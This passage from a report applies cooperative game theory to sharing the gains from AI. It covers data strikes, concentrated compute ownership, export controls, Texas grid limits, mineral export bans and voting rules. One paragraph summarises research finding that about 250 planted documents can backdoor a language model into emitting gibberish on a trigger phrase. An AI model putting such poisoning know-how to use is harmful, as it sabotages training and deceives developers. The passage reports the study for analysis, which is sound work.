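Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which puts the last term at about 0.163. Suppose one prolific person wrote a million of those tokens, enough for several long books. Removing that person's work would raise the error by about 0.00000003, which nobody could detect. Larger withdrawals have visible effects:

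| Share of the data withdrawn | Rise in error | Same effect as shrinking the model from 70 billion parameters to |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 | 69 billion |
| 10% | 0.005 | 59 billion |
| 50% | 0.035 | 25 billion |
| 90% | 0.148 | 3.5 billion |

If everyone were that prolific, 1.4 million people would have written the whole data set. The damage each could do by leaving alone adds up to about 0.046 across all 1.4 million. If 90% of them left together, they would do more than three times that damage, even though fewer people had left. A company that bargains with one person at a time can therefore pay far less in total than the whole data set is worth to it.

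Later researchers have estimated somewhat different constants for the formula, which also treats all text as interchangeable. A small group with unusual data could therefore matter more than the table suggests. If the speakers of a minor language withdrew everything they had written, the average error would hardly change, but the model might become useless in that language.

People who are similar weaken each other's bargaining position when they sell their data. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues show in *Too Much Data* (2022) that when one person's data reveal a lot about others, a platform can buy data for very little. Anyone who refuses to sell gains little privacy, because the platform can infer most of the missing facts from the data of similar people.

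### Strikes, defections and planted signals

In *Data Strikes* (2019), Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated collective refusal by removing some users' ratings from public film-rating data, retraining a recommender system and measuring how much worse its recommendations became. They also compared a strike, in which people keep using the service but deny it their data, with a boycott, in which the company loses them as customers too. Large strikes did noticeable damage, but organising one is difficult because each striker accepts worse recommendations while adding almost no pressure on the company.

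Strikers can do better if they take their data to a competitor. Vincent and Hecht simulated this in 2021 as "conscious data contribution". In some cases, when 20% of users gave their data to a small rival, the rival got 80% of the way to the original company's best performance. The first data a company receives improve its system most, so a minority can help a newcomer far more than it can hurt an incumbent. Giving data to a rival is also much closer to blocking than a strike is, because the coalition produces something for its own members, although a rival building a frontier AI system would still need chips.

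People can also stay and change what they supply. Moritz Hardt and colleagues work out the mathematics of this in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). A fraction $\alpha$ of the people in a data set plant a signal in their own records and pair it with a label they want the system to learn. Let $\xi$ be the fraction of everyone else's records that carry the signal by chance, and $\Delta$ the margin by which those records favour some other label. If the company's algorithm learns the best prediction from the mixed data, the signal produces the desired label at least this often:

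$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

If one in a thousand of the other records carries the signal and $\Delta$ is at its maximum of 1, a group that makes up 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the guaranteed success rate is close to zero. The signal must be rare because the group has to outweigh the other records that contain it.

The researchers tested the idea on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, using a language model trained to predict people's skills. Participants inserted an unusual character at intervals in their CVs. Across more than two thousand training runs, groups that supplied well under 1% of the data could control the model's predictions for CVs that contained the character. Joachim Baumann and Celestine Mendler-Dünner later applied a similar strategy to music. In their simulations, fans who controlled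 less than 0.01% of the training playlists got a song recommended tens of times more often than other songs that appeared equally often in the training data.

For large language models, the number of malicious documents planted in the training data may matter more than their share of it. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 such documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its prompt. About the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model was trained on over twenty times as much ordinary text.

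None of this gives ordinary people a share of AI by itself. Freelancers who steer a prediction about their own CVs gain something, but they can't take computing time or income that way. People who plant gibberish in the data only cause harm. Counting the ability to do this as part of their endowment would reward sabotage, much as counting the ability to impose a blockade rewards the country that has it. Companies can also filter their data once they know what to look for.

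### Withdrawal after training

Timing is the greatest weakness of a data strike. Suppose a trained model earns 100 a year and new data would add 8. Before training, everyone whose data the model needed could together have stopped the owner from earning any of the 100. After training, they can deny the owner only the additional 8. If they bargain as one and split the gain from cooperation equally with the owner, they get 4.

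In May 2024, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a partnership with OpenAI. Some users responded by trying to delete or deface their answers, but moderators restored the posts and suspended some of the accounts. The users had published under a licence they couldn't revoke, and many AI developers had copied the site long before.

Website owners have had somewhat more success withholding future data. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) audited C4, a large collection of web pages that developers use for training. It found that within a year, site owners had fully restricted about 5% of C4's tokens, and more than 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. These restrictions are a kind of data strike, but they stop only crawlers that comply with them and leave older copies in place.

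A legal rule could let contributors take more with them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete photos it had misused and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. Courts more often award money. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors 1.5 billion dollars, about 3,000 dollars for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle claims over pirated copies, but it kept its models. If contributors could force the deletion of any model that had learned from their data, they would regain the bargaining position they had before training. Any one contributor could then demand the destruction of a system that serves everyone else, which is hard to defend when that person's text made no detectable difference to it.

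Synthetic data, which AI systems generate themselves, could weaken the remaining threat. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games, and beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. In mathematics and programming, as in Go, a computer can often check the answer. Elsewhere the results are more mixed. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the output of the one before. But Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that the deterioration stops if developers add synthetic data to the original human data instead of replacing it. A company with a good archive of human data would therefore be fairly safe from a strike.

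It would still need people for what no archive contains, such as news, changing tastes and the results of experiments nobody has run. Specialists who are paid to write and grade answers for AI companies also hold something the companies can't yet generate. Much like the experienced workers in the payroll records, they keep their leverage as long as a model can't learn to replace them from what they have already supplied.

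## Compute as a starting holding, and why concentration matters

People who withdraw their labour or data from a shared AI still need chips to run their own, and few have any. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and a few governments can restrict who buys more. This concentration conflicts with the assumption in core convergence that every principal is small.

### Who owns the chips, who uses them and where they are

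Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is equivalent to 5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its unit. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. If the total were divided equally among everyone on Earth, about 400 people would share the equivalent of one H100.

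Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them, and notes that a company may have pledged its data centre as security for a loan. A withdrawal rule would need a stricter definition of ownership, because investors and lenders might object if the company left with the chips.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, but both rented nearly all of them from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. If a withdrawal rule credits chips to their legal owner, OpenAI could leave a shared arrangement with its trained models but almost no chips to run them on. If the rule credits chips to whoever is using them, Google could lose control of hardware it paid for. The rule can't credit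 both the owner and the user, because that would count the same chips twice.

The distribution is different again when measured by physical location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single American cluster that serves Anthropic.

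Chinese companies can also use chips that they neither own lawfully nor keep in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, counted smuggled chips and chips rented abroad and arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Against a world total of about 20 million, that is 14%. So China's holding is about 5%, 10% or 14% of the world's AI compute, depending on whether one counts lawful ownership, location or access. (The dates and methods also differ, so the three figures are only roughly comparable.)

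### Control without ownership

Governments can control chips they don't own, but neither a company's nationality nor a chip's location is enough to establish that control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) separates companies' nationality from the location of the activities. Swiss companies occupy nine of the supply chain positions it records, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies occupy one position, while Vietnam hosts four.

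The United States has gone further and claimed a say over foreign-owned chips in other countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary of a rule issued that November, says suppliers need a US licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100s and estimates that roughly a fifth of the computing power available to Chinese companies is abroad. A Malaysian company with a data centre in Malaysia could therefore need Washington's permission to obtain chips for a large Chinese customer.

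A licence affects the characteristic function $v(S)$ rather than the endowment $\omega_i$, because its holder can't consume it or divide it among a coalition's members. Suppose a data-centre owner and an AI developer can earn 12 together once they have new chips. If they can buy the chips freely, the Shapley value gives each of them 6. If they need a licence, no coalition earns anything without the country that issues it. The Shapley value then gives each of the three parties 4, and the core contains every division of the 12, including one that gives everything to the licensing country.

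Smuggling weakens the country's position. If smuggled chips let the owner and the developer earn 3 without a licence, the country's Shapley value falls from 4 to 3, and it can get at most 9 in the core. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and reports that American policymakers are increasingly interested in technology that verifies a chip's location. In the example, technology that stopped all smuggling would return the country's Shapley value to 4.

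The licence is powerful because the alternatives are poor. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. New chips also matter more than old ones, because the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the chips sold in the latest year make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. If a country could no longer buy or make chips, its share of the world total would fall by more than half within a year, even though it kept all the chips it had.

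Other countries have some of this power too. Atradius, a credit insurer, describes an AI supply chain in which Taiwan dominates chip production, China dominates rare earth exports, and the United States controls chip design and cloud infrastructure. If each of them could stop the others from building advanced AI systems, few divisions would be unstable, as in the commune where nobody could leave with land.

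How far the United States will use its power is also uncertain. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the November rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considers a mixture of enforcement and deal-making with China more likely than a consistent policy of either kind. Writing the licence into $v(S)$ would therefore mean guessing at future American policy.

### Two left gloves and three right gloves

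When something is scarce, its owners can have great bargaining power even if none of them is large. Shapley illustrates this with a market for gloves. Some people have one left glove each and others have one right glove each. A matched pair is worth 1 and an odd glove is worth nothing, so a coalition is worth the number of pairs it can make:

$$v(S) = \min(\text{left gloves in } S,\ \text{right gloves in } S)$$

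Suppose there are two left gloves and three right gloves, which make two pairs. Any four people who include both left-glove owners can also make two pairs, so in the core those four must receive the whole value of 2. The right-glove owner they leave out gets nothing. Since any of the three could be left out, none of them gets anything, and each left-glove owner gets 1.

The Shapley value is kinder to the long side. A right-glove owner who joins a group adds a pair only if the group already has more left gloves than right ones. The chance of this is 0 for someone who arrives first, 1/2 for the second to arrive, 1/6 for the third, 1/2 for the fourth and 0 for the last. Every position is equally likely, so the value is

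$$\frac{1}{5}\left(0 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{2} + 0\right) = \frac{7}{30} \approx 0.233$$

The three right-glove owners together get 0.7, which leaves 0.65 for each left-glove owner. This division isn't stable, because one owner from each side could leave and split 1 between them, which is more than the 0.883 they get in total under this division. In larger markets with the same proportions, the Shapley value moves towards the market outcome. With four left gloves and six right ones, a right-glove owner's value is 0.194.

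Applied to AI, each left glove is a unit of compute and each right glove is a user with a task and the means to pay. When there are more users than units of compute, the owners take all of the gain. Like the labourers who would work only as a group, the three users can refuse to deal separately. Their joint Shapley value then rises from 0.7 to 1, and the core includes every division that gives them between nothing and the full 2.

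The comparison with AI is imperfect, mostly because real users are not interchangeable. Suppose three users value a unit of compute at 10, 6 and 4, and two owners each have one unit they don't need. In the core, the price is between 4 and 6, so the first user gains at least 4. The third user gains nothing, and neither does the second if the price is 6. This example assumes that people can pay what compute is worth to them, but a poor person with an urgent need would count as a low bidder.

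Compute also differs from gloves because an owner without customers can use its chips to train models or improve its own products, and one chip can serve many users in turn. The supply of compute can also change. Epoch reports that demand still exceeds supply, but if supply ever exceeded demand, all the gains in the glove market would go to the other side. With four left gloves and three right ones, each right-glove owner gets 1 and the left-glove owners get nothing.

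### The same gloves with fewer owners

That reversal depends on how many people own the left gloves. Suppose there are still four left gloves and three users, but the number of owners varies.

| Who owns the four left gloves | What each user gets in the core | Shapley value to each user |
|---|---|---|
| Four owners with one each | 1 | 0.64 |
| Two owners with two each | 1 | 0.57 |
| One owner with all four | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 |

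With two or more owners, one of them always has a spare glove and can undercut the others until the price is zero. A single owner has no competitor, so the core includes a division in which the users get nothing, even though there are enough gloves for everyone. Building more data centres may therefore do little for users if the same company owns them all.

### A bound on the distance from the market

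Core convergence has a version that measures the effect of large holders. Egbert Dierker in 1975 and Robert Anderson in 1978 proved results for a single finite population, without the identical copies that the Debreu-Scarf theorem needs. Let there be $I$ principals and $L$ goods, and scale the prices so that they add up to 1. For every division $x$ in the core, there are prices $p$ such that

$$\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left|\,p\cdot(x_i-\omega_i)\,\right| \ \le\ \frac{2L}{I}\,M$$

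Here $M$ is the largest amount of any one good that any single principal starts with. The left side is the average gap between the value of what people receive and the value of what they brought, which is zero in a competitive equilibrium. A second bound, twice as large, limits how much cheaper, on average, a bundle people prefer could be than their own. The theorem mainly requires that people prefer having more of every good, and it doesn't require them to like mixtures.

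Suppose there are two goods and eight billion people, who hold one unit of each good on average. Because the prices add up to 1, average wealth is also 1. If nobody holds more than 1,000 units of either good, the bound is

$$\frac{2 \times 2}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = 0.0000005$$

so the average gap is at most a twentieth of a thousandth of one per cent of average wealth. If one principal holds a tenth of one good, $M$ is 800 million and the bound is 0.4, or 40% of average wealth.

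With the same average holdings, a principal who has a fraction $s$ of some good has $sI$ units of it, so the bound is

$$\frac{2L}{I} \times sI = 2Ls$$

The bound doesn't depend directly on the number of people, so a larger population brings the core closer to the market only if the largest holder's share shrinks as the population grows. If compute is one of two goods and Google holds a quarter of it, the bound is 1. The average gap can never exceed 2, because the things people receive and the things they brought each have an average value of 1. With ten goods, a principal who holds a tenth of just one of them raises the bound to 2, so the theorem no longer restricts the gap.

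If the bound is loose, this theorem leaves open whether the core is far from the market. The bound also depends on who counts as the principal. If Google's chips count as the endowments of its many shareholders, the largest holding is much smaller and the bound is tighter. But shareholders can't each withdraw a few chips and join a coalition of their choice. Google's management decides what happens to the chips, so for blocking purposes the chips count as one large holding.

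### Competition among the largest owners

Benyamin Shitovitz's *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1973) adds a few large traders to Aumann's continuum of small ones and shows that the outcome can still be competitive. If there are at least two large traders, all with the same endowment and preferences, then, under standard assumptions, every division in the core is a competitive equilibrium. The two owners with two gloves each are a small example, because if one tries to keep an advantage, the other can offer the small traders slightly better terms.

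The five largest owners of compute compete with each other, but they differ in size and in what they want from their chips. On Epoch's figures, Google has about 25% of the world total and the other four average between 11 and 12%. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle rent out computing power, while Meta has no cloud division. Competition among them doesn't remove US export controls, because only the US government can issue the licences.

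A monopolist does not always benefit from a larger core. *Disadvantageous Monopolies* (Aumann, 1973) gives examples in which core divisions leave a monopolist worse off than the competitive equilibrium would. A merger can have a similar effect. Consider a market in which three owners have one unit of compute each, and two users can each turn up to two units into a gain of 1 per unit. Compute is scarce, so the only division in the core gives each owner 1 and the users nothing. If the owners merge, the core includes divisions that give the new company anything from 1 to 3. The company cannot get more than the total of 3 that the owners received before the merger, and it may get much less.

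Before the merger, two owners could leave with one user and put both their units to use. If the users were getting anything, the owners could use this possibility to play them off against each other. The merged company can only bring all three units to a coalition, and one of them goes to waste if it deals with a single user. So it needs both users more than the separate owners did. (In practice, a company could divide its chips among several customers and keep some back, which would restore much of its power. The example depends on the company joining a coalition whole or not at all.)

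Edgeworth doubted that real economies would converge, because firms and syndicates with market power act as single large traders. His doubt applies most strongly to production, and compute is a means of production. The theorem fits consumption better, since even the richest person consumes only a small part of the world's annual output. If we take the output of AI as given and let people bring their incomes to the market, the core should therefore be close to the competitive equilibria. Concentration would still affect what people could buy, because some of those incomes would come from owning compute.

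### What the owners paid and what others contributed

So far, this report has treated compute as belonging to its owners because they possess it. The moral case for their ownership begins with lawful purchase. The companies bought their chips from willing sellers, and in Nozick's theory a holding is just if its owner received it through voluntary exchange from someone entitled to it, however unequal the outcome. The companies also risked losing money, as many buyers of expensive hardware have, and people who would not have shared the loss have a weak claim to the gain.

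The need for future investment is also a reason to treat compute as its owners' starting holding. The Carnegie Endowment expects companies and governments to spend almost a trillion dollars on data centres worldwide. Private investors would hesitate to fund them if a shared AI might treat the chips as common property as soon as they were running.

That argument supports giving owners a return on their investment, but not necessarily as much as they can get. Suppose each left glove cost 0.3 to make. Nobody will make left gloves without expecting to receive more than 0.3 for each, enough to cover the risk. In the core with two left gloves and three right ones, the owners of left gloves receive 1 per glove. Much of the difference comes from scarcity, and a rule that left them with 0.5 might encourage almost as much production. How much owners need to keep is an empirical question, but they will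 need more for a risky new chip factory than for a data centre that is already full of customers.

Critics of present holdings can point out that public money helped build them. US national laboratories helped develop the extreme ultraviolet lithography that manufacturers use to make the most advanced chips, and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for American chip production. Mariana Mazzucato argues in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013) that governments often pay for the riskiest early research while private companies collect most of the rewards. The companies can reply that governments published much of this research for anyone to use and didn't ask for a share. That is a reasonable answer to a government that later regrets its terms, but less convincing to taxpayers who had no say in them. Even if the taxpayers' claim succeeds, it belongs mainly to people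 in the few countries that paid, and gives very little to a farmer in Malawi.

A broader objection is that the owners were partly lucky. Nvidia designed its early graphics chips for video games, and CoreWeave, which now rents computing power to OpenAI, began by mining cryptocurrency. Both made good decisions later, but neither foresaw the demand for language models when it started. Dworkin distinguished the luck of a deliberate gamble, whose results people may fairly keep, from luck they did not choose. Buying a warehouse full of chips is a deliberate gamble, which favours the owners. But Dworkin assumed that people started with equal resources and could have placed the same bet, and hardly anyone can afford that many chips.

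Some investors inherited the money they gambled, and some fortunes go back to land or labour taken by force. Nozick accepted that past injustice can undermine a present title to property, and his theory includes a principle of rectification for such cases. He didn't claim that existing fortunes meet his theory's conditions for just ownership. But tracing old injustices through the shares of a modern technology company would be close to impossible, since pension funds and small savers also own many of those shares.

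Export controls weaken the argument from voluntary exchange more directly. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute partly because the US government has prevented Nvidia from selling them its best chips, even when they were willing to pay full price. There may be good security reasons for the ban, but the argument from voluntary exchange can't justify the part of the distribution that results from it.

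## Territory, energy and minerals as starting holdings

The companies that own most of the world's AI chips still need somewhere to put them. A data centre takes up land, draws power from a grid and often uses a lot of water for cooling, and its equipment contains metals that few countries refine. Governments control access to all of these, usually without owning them. A rancher may own the land and a private firm the power station, but the data centre can't draw power from the public grid if the state refuses to connect it.

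Refined metal and generated electricity are goods, so they can be part of an endowment $\omega_i$. Permission to build, connect or export, like a chip licence, affects $v(S)$ instead.

### A pause on the Texas grid

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres waiting to join the Texas grid. According to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator ERCOT responded the same day by pausing approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. In September Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended its pause.

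Texas got information from data-centre firms by threatening to refuse their projects, after simply asking had failed. *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* (Jacobs) reports that only 28 of 377 firms had answered an earlier survey about power and water. The audit put more than 250 questions, some about finance and ownership, to over 400 projects, and 95% had replied by early December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). ERCOT then asked the projects for permission to publish their individual answers. This time they could refuse without losing their place in the queue, and only six were willing.

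Texas is also drafting standard terms for large electricity users. Under a contract proposed in November, a data centre would pay the full cost of its connection and disclose its energy and water use, and ERCOT could reallocate some of its transmission capacity in specified circumstances. A state law passed in 2025 already requires large users to accept disconnection in an emergency (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase Project*). The state can therefore cut off electricity even after a company has built its data centre and can no longer easily move.

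It is less clear how much construction the pause prevented. The queue held more than 1,800 projects requesting 474 gigawatts, over five times the grid's record demand, and the chair of the state's utility commission had said in June that much of that demand would never materialize. Data centres with their own power plants didn't need ERCOT's approval, and neither did those around El Paso, which is outside its grid. Kern, whose column relies partly on other outlets' reporting, finds that the projects under construction in Texas tend to have their own power. The pause mainly delayed developers who needed the public grid.

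### Indium phosphide and gallium

China's export controls reach further, because they affect data centres in other countries. Lasers made with indium phosphide send data between AI chips through optical fibre. *China’s control over indium phosphide exports threatens AI data centre rollout* (Chen and Mo, 2026) reports that the material has no substitute in this technology. China has required a licence to export it since February 2025. The average price of a six-inch wafer has since risen by 250%, to $5,000, though rapidly growing demand probably accounts for part of the increase.

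AXT, an American firm, was one of the companies that had to wait. It is the world's second-largest producer of these wafers and makes most of them in China. It received its first permits in June 2025. AXT (2026) told investors the following January that it had received fewer permits than expected and could not fill more of its December orders. Its largest competitor, Sumitomo of Japan, reported no effect on its production. American ownership didn't protect AXT, because its factories were on Chinese territory.

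AXT's indium phosphide revenue still reached a record $30.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $3.6 million a year earlier, according to Semiconductor Today's *AXT returns to profit, driven by record quarterly revenue from InP*. China accounted for more than half of AXT's total revenue. The export licences seem to have delayed foreign customers, while Chinese customers, who needed none, bought more.

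In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, a metal used in power electronics for data centres, in retaliation for American chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later, and The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 27 January 2027. Trade did not return to normal after the suspension because exporters still needed licences. Hart and Funaiole (2026), in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem*, found that China's exports of unprocessed gallium had fallen by 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by the following spring, when the price outside China reached a record $1,850 per kilogram.

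American buyers found other sellers, mostly in countries that recycle gallium from chip-making scrap. Schnebele (2026) estimates in *Gallium*, a US Geological Survey summary, that US imports of the metal rose from 11 to 25 tonnes in 2025, though imports of gallium arsenide wafers fell by about a quarter.

A state might prefer to withhold such a metal rather than sell it, because a cutoff can cost buyers far more than they pay for the metal. The United States spent about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, the U.S. Geological Survey had estimated that a total Chinese ban on gallium and germanium could cost the American economy about $3.4 billion. A metal's blocking power depends on how much production would stop without any, which its price doesn't measure because price reflects what one more kilogram is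 worth to a buyer.

### When states are the members

So far, Texas and China have each counted as one player. But when a coalition's members are states, governments judge whether those states gain. A Texan landowner and a developer who would both profit from a data centre on the public grid can't form a coalition without the state's permission, and farmers who fear for their water can't form one to stop a project the state has approved. A state's preferences can also change suddenly after an election. Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has promised a moratorium of her own.

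Core convergence is of little help here because there are only about 200 states and some are very large. China, for example, produces 99% of the world's newly extracted gallium. In a two-good economy with a holder that large, Anderson's bound no longer limits the average gap.

Treating states as single players also hides how many people live in each one. Suppose one state has 1 million residents and another has 50 million. Each has one site with enough land, water and power for a data centre. A developer owns chips for two data centres, and each data centre would earn $10 billion a year after all costs. Together, the developer and either state can earn $10 billion a year, and the developer and both states can earn $20 billion. Nobody can earn anything without the developer.

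A state that joins a group adds $10 billion if the developer is already there, which happens in half of all orders of arrival. The Shapley value therefore gives each state $5 billion and the developer $10 billion. If each government shares its income equally among its residents, the payments are

$$\frac{\$5\text{ billion}}{1\text{ million}} = \$5{,}000 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\$5\text{ billion}}{50\text{ million}} = \$100$$

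The two states get the same amount because each adds the same amount to any group it joins, but this gives the small state 50 times as much per resident. A single fund holding both sites for all 51 million people would also get $10 billion, half of the $20 billion total, and could pay each person $196.

The model also does not require a government to share the money. The philosopher Leif Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* (2016) that a country's resources belong to its people, and that a ruler who sells those resources without being accountable to them is selling stolen goods.

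### Other sites and other suppliers

With two sites, each state could get anything from nothing to $10 billion in the core. If a third state has an identical site and the developer still has chips for only two data centres, the developer can do without any one of the states, so the core gives all three nothing. The Shapley value falls less steeply, from $5 billion to $2.5 billion for each state.

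Data-centre developers seem to have a choice of sites. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that Texas gives them more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks, which it would have little reason to do if they had nowhere else to go. But the same article notes that New York began a year-long halt in July 2026. If many places refuse at once, those still willing to host can ask for more.

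Materials are harder to replace quickly. AXT and Sumitomo together make almost 80% of the world's indium phosphide wafers, and analysts told Chen and Mo that a new plant usually takes two to three years. The American manufacturer Coherent is doubling its wafer capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027.

Gallium is plentiful and found outside China, but other countries lack working plants to extract it. Schnebele estimates that the world's bauxite, the ore of aluminium, contains over a million tonnes of gallium, more than a thousand years of output at the 2025 rate. Hungary, Germany and Kazakhstan closed their plants between 2013 and 2016, and Hart and Funaiole don't expect the new projects that the United States is funding to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

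On this evidence, a state's power to withhold any one of these materials might last a few years. That is still long enough to matter, because a country that can't add new chips falls behind quickly.

### Does a territory belong to those who hold it?

In 1962 the United Nations General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have a right to permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. The philosopher David Miller defends a similar view in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). He argues that a nation needs to control the place where it lives in order to govern itself, and that over generations its members improve the land and become attached to it. John Locke had already argued that individuals come to own land by improving it through their work.

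On the national view, a nation that refuses a shared AI can keep everything in its territory, but a few dissatisfied residents can't withdraw a proportional share of it.

Critics reply that neither argument covers the whole value of a site. A million people can govern themselves without collecting $5,000 each from a river none of them made, and many nations acquired their land by conquest. Rawls answered part of this in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) by arguing that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture, citing Japan, which grew rich with few resources, and Argentina, which struggled with many. Gallium partly supports him, because bauxite was worth little as a source of gallium until somebody built plants to extract it. But Hart and Funaiole attribute China's dominance in gallium largely to industrial policies that drove competitors out. Improvement can justify China's claim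 to the gallium it refines, but hardly its claim to the extra bargaining power it gained when other countries' plants closed.

Mathias Risse's *On Global Justice* (2012) argues that humanity owns the earth in common because nobody made it, so everyone must have an equal opportunity to meet their basic needs from its resources. On this view, a departing coalition could take as much as its members need, but not an equal share of everything. Suppose that meeting basic needs takes $150 of resource income per person. The large state's residents would each be $50 short, so together they could claim $2.5 billion from the small state, whose residents would keep $2,500 each.

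This claim seems too weak to decide how to share AI, since people can have enough food and shelter and still be shut out of most of what AI produces. Risse can answer that people with very different beliefs can accept a modest claim, and that his view also has consequences for migration. On his view, a country that uses its resources much less intensively than others has no good reason to keep immigrants out. The small state could keep its site but would have to admit more people. If 24.5 million moved there, each state would have 25.5 million residents and one site.

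The left-libertarian Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that people own themselves and that each is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Whoever holds more than their share owes the difference to a global fund. Under this rule, any coalition could leave with its members' equal shares, wherever they live.

| Who owns the two sites | Each resident of the small state gets | Each resident of the large state gets |
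|---|---|---|
| Each nation owns its own | $5,000 | $100 |
| Humanity, with a claim to basic needs | $2,500 | $150 |
| Every person equally | $196 | $196 |

Miller objects that no neutral method exists for valuing a territory. Suppose the residents of a valley consider it sacred and refuse to flood it for a dam. The AI boom could still raise the valley's value as a power source, and they would owe more each year for land they never meant to sell. A defender of Steiner can reply that their refusal leaves the people they exclude worse off, and that the payment compensates those people. That is a fair answer if the residents can afford the payment, but if they can't, they might have to build the dam to raise the money.

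Michael Otsuka, another left-libertarian, thinks equal shares are unfair to people who need more to live equally well. In *Libertarianism without Inequality* (2003) he argues that people may claim resources only if they leave everyone else an equally good opportunity for welfare. Suppose two people have $392 between them, and one must spend $100 on electricity for medical equipment. Steiner's rule gives each $196, while Otsuka's gives $246 to the person with the equipment and $146 to the other, so that both have $146 for everything else. Under Otsuka's rule, a coalition with many disabled members could take more than an equally large coalition without them.

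Otsuka's rule needs far more information than Steiner's, and people have a reason to misreport it, as they do with lump-sum transfers. Otsuka's defenders can point out that some needs, such as the need for a ventilator, are easy to verify, and that a rule correcting only for those would still come closer to equal opportunity than a flat payment.

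## Votes as blocking power

When a group withdraws from a shared AI and takes its own land, chips or labour with it, everyone else keeps what belongs to them. But a group with enough votes decides for everyone, including those who voted against it, and its decision can cover what those people hold. If a bare majority of humanity could decide how to divide a shared AI's computing time, that majority could take all of it.

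With votes, the withdrawal rule therefore becomes a decision rule, which specifies the coalitions that can decide. Game theorists call such a list of winning coalitions a simple game. If there is one unit to divide, the characteristic function has only two values:

$$v(S) = 1 \ \text{ if } S \text{ wins}, \qquad v(S) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If two groups each hold half the world's chips, both can do something with their share, but if they each hold half the votes, both may be powerless, while a group with 51% of the votes controls everything.

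### Three people and one unit

Suppose Kofi, Lena and Mei must divide one unit of computing time, and each wants as much as possible. Under majority rule any two of them can decide, so a division is in the core only if every pair already has the whole unit:

$$x_K + x_L \ge 1, \qquad x_K + x_M \ge 1, \qquad x_L + x_M \ge 1$$

Adding these up shows that the three would need 1.5 units between them, but they have only 1. Every division therefore leaves some pair able to block it, so the core is empty. If they start with equal shares, Kofi and Lena can vote for half each and nothing for Mei. Mei can then offer Kofi 0.6 and keep 0.4. Lena can respond by offering Mei an even split that leaves Kofi out, and some pair can always replace the latest division with another.

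Under unanimity, all three must agree to any decision. They can't all gain from changing a division that already uses the whole unit, so every such division is in the core, including one that gives everything to Mei. The commune that let nobody take land had the same problem.

If we return to majority rule but give Kofi a veto, he can decide with either of the others, but Lena and Mei can't decide without him. In the core, Kofi and Lena must together get the whole unit, which leaves nothing for Mei. The same is true of Kofi and Mei, which leaves nothing for Lena, so Kofi gets everything. Lena and Mei undercut each other for his support, as B and C did when A owned all the chip-hours.

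| Rule | Core | Shapley value for Kofi, Lena and Mei |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | empty | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Unanimity | every division of the whole unit | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
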